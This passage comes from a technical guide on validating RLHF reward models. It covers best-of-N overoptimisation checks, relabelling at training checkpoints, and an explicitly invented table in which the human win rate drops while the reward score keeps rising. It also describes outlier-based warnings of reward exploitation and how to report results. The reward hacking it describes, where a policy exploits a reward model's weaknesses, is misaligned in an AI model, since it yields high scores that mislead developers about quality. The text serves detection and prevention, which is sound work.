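5. During training, repeat the labelling at several checkpoints with new answers from the current policy.

The fourth step is to check for overoptimisation before training begins. For problems with checkable solutions, PPE automates this check by measuring how often the reward model's chosen answer is correct as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. On a set of coding problems, many reward models did worse as the number grew. If people's preference for the reward model's choices peaks at 16 candidates and falls at 64, the reward model already overrates some of the policy's answers. A steady rise is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, because PPO can move the policy much further than best-of-64 sampling does.

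The fifth step is necessary because the first test describes only the starting policy. In this invented example, people compare the current policy with the starting one on 400 held-out prompts at each checkpoint, and also label pairs of the current policy's answers:

| KL from the starting policy | Average score | Accuracy on the current policy's answers | Human win rate against the starting policy |
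|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 76% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 74% | 62% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 68% | 66% |
| 20 | 2.2 | 57% | 57% |

Between the last two checkpoints, the win rate falls by nine points, which chance would not easily explain with 400 comparisons. The average score does not reveal this drop because it rises throughout. The developers should return to the checkpoint at a KL of 10. They can then stop, or train a new reward model on recent answers before continuing.

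Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of updating the reward model in this way. If a run covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

$$b\,d\log k.$$

This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up, so it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. Developers also need to reserve some prompts for testing at every stage.

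Human labels are slow to collect, so an automatic warning can help decide when to collect them. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, report that answers exploiting a reward model's weaknesses lie far from the starting policy's answers in their reward model's internal representations. They track the share of these outliers during training and suggest stopping early when it rises. They designed the method for their own type of reward model and used GPT-4 to identify the exploitative answers, so a warning is better treated as a reason to collect human labels than as proof of exploitation.

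When developers publish the score, they should state the reward model's intended use beside it. For example, they could write: "On 400 held-out household questions, the reward model ranked 74 percent of answer pairs from policy P correctly (95 percent interval: 70 to 78). It is intended for best-of-16 sampling from P and has not been tested for reinforcement learning." A report on reinforcement learning should also name the base models of the policy and the reward model, the source of the training prompts, and the KL divergence at the last human check, because a result measured at a KL of 10 does not cover a run that continues to 30.
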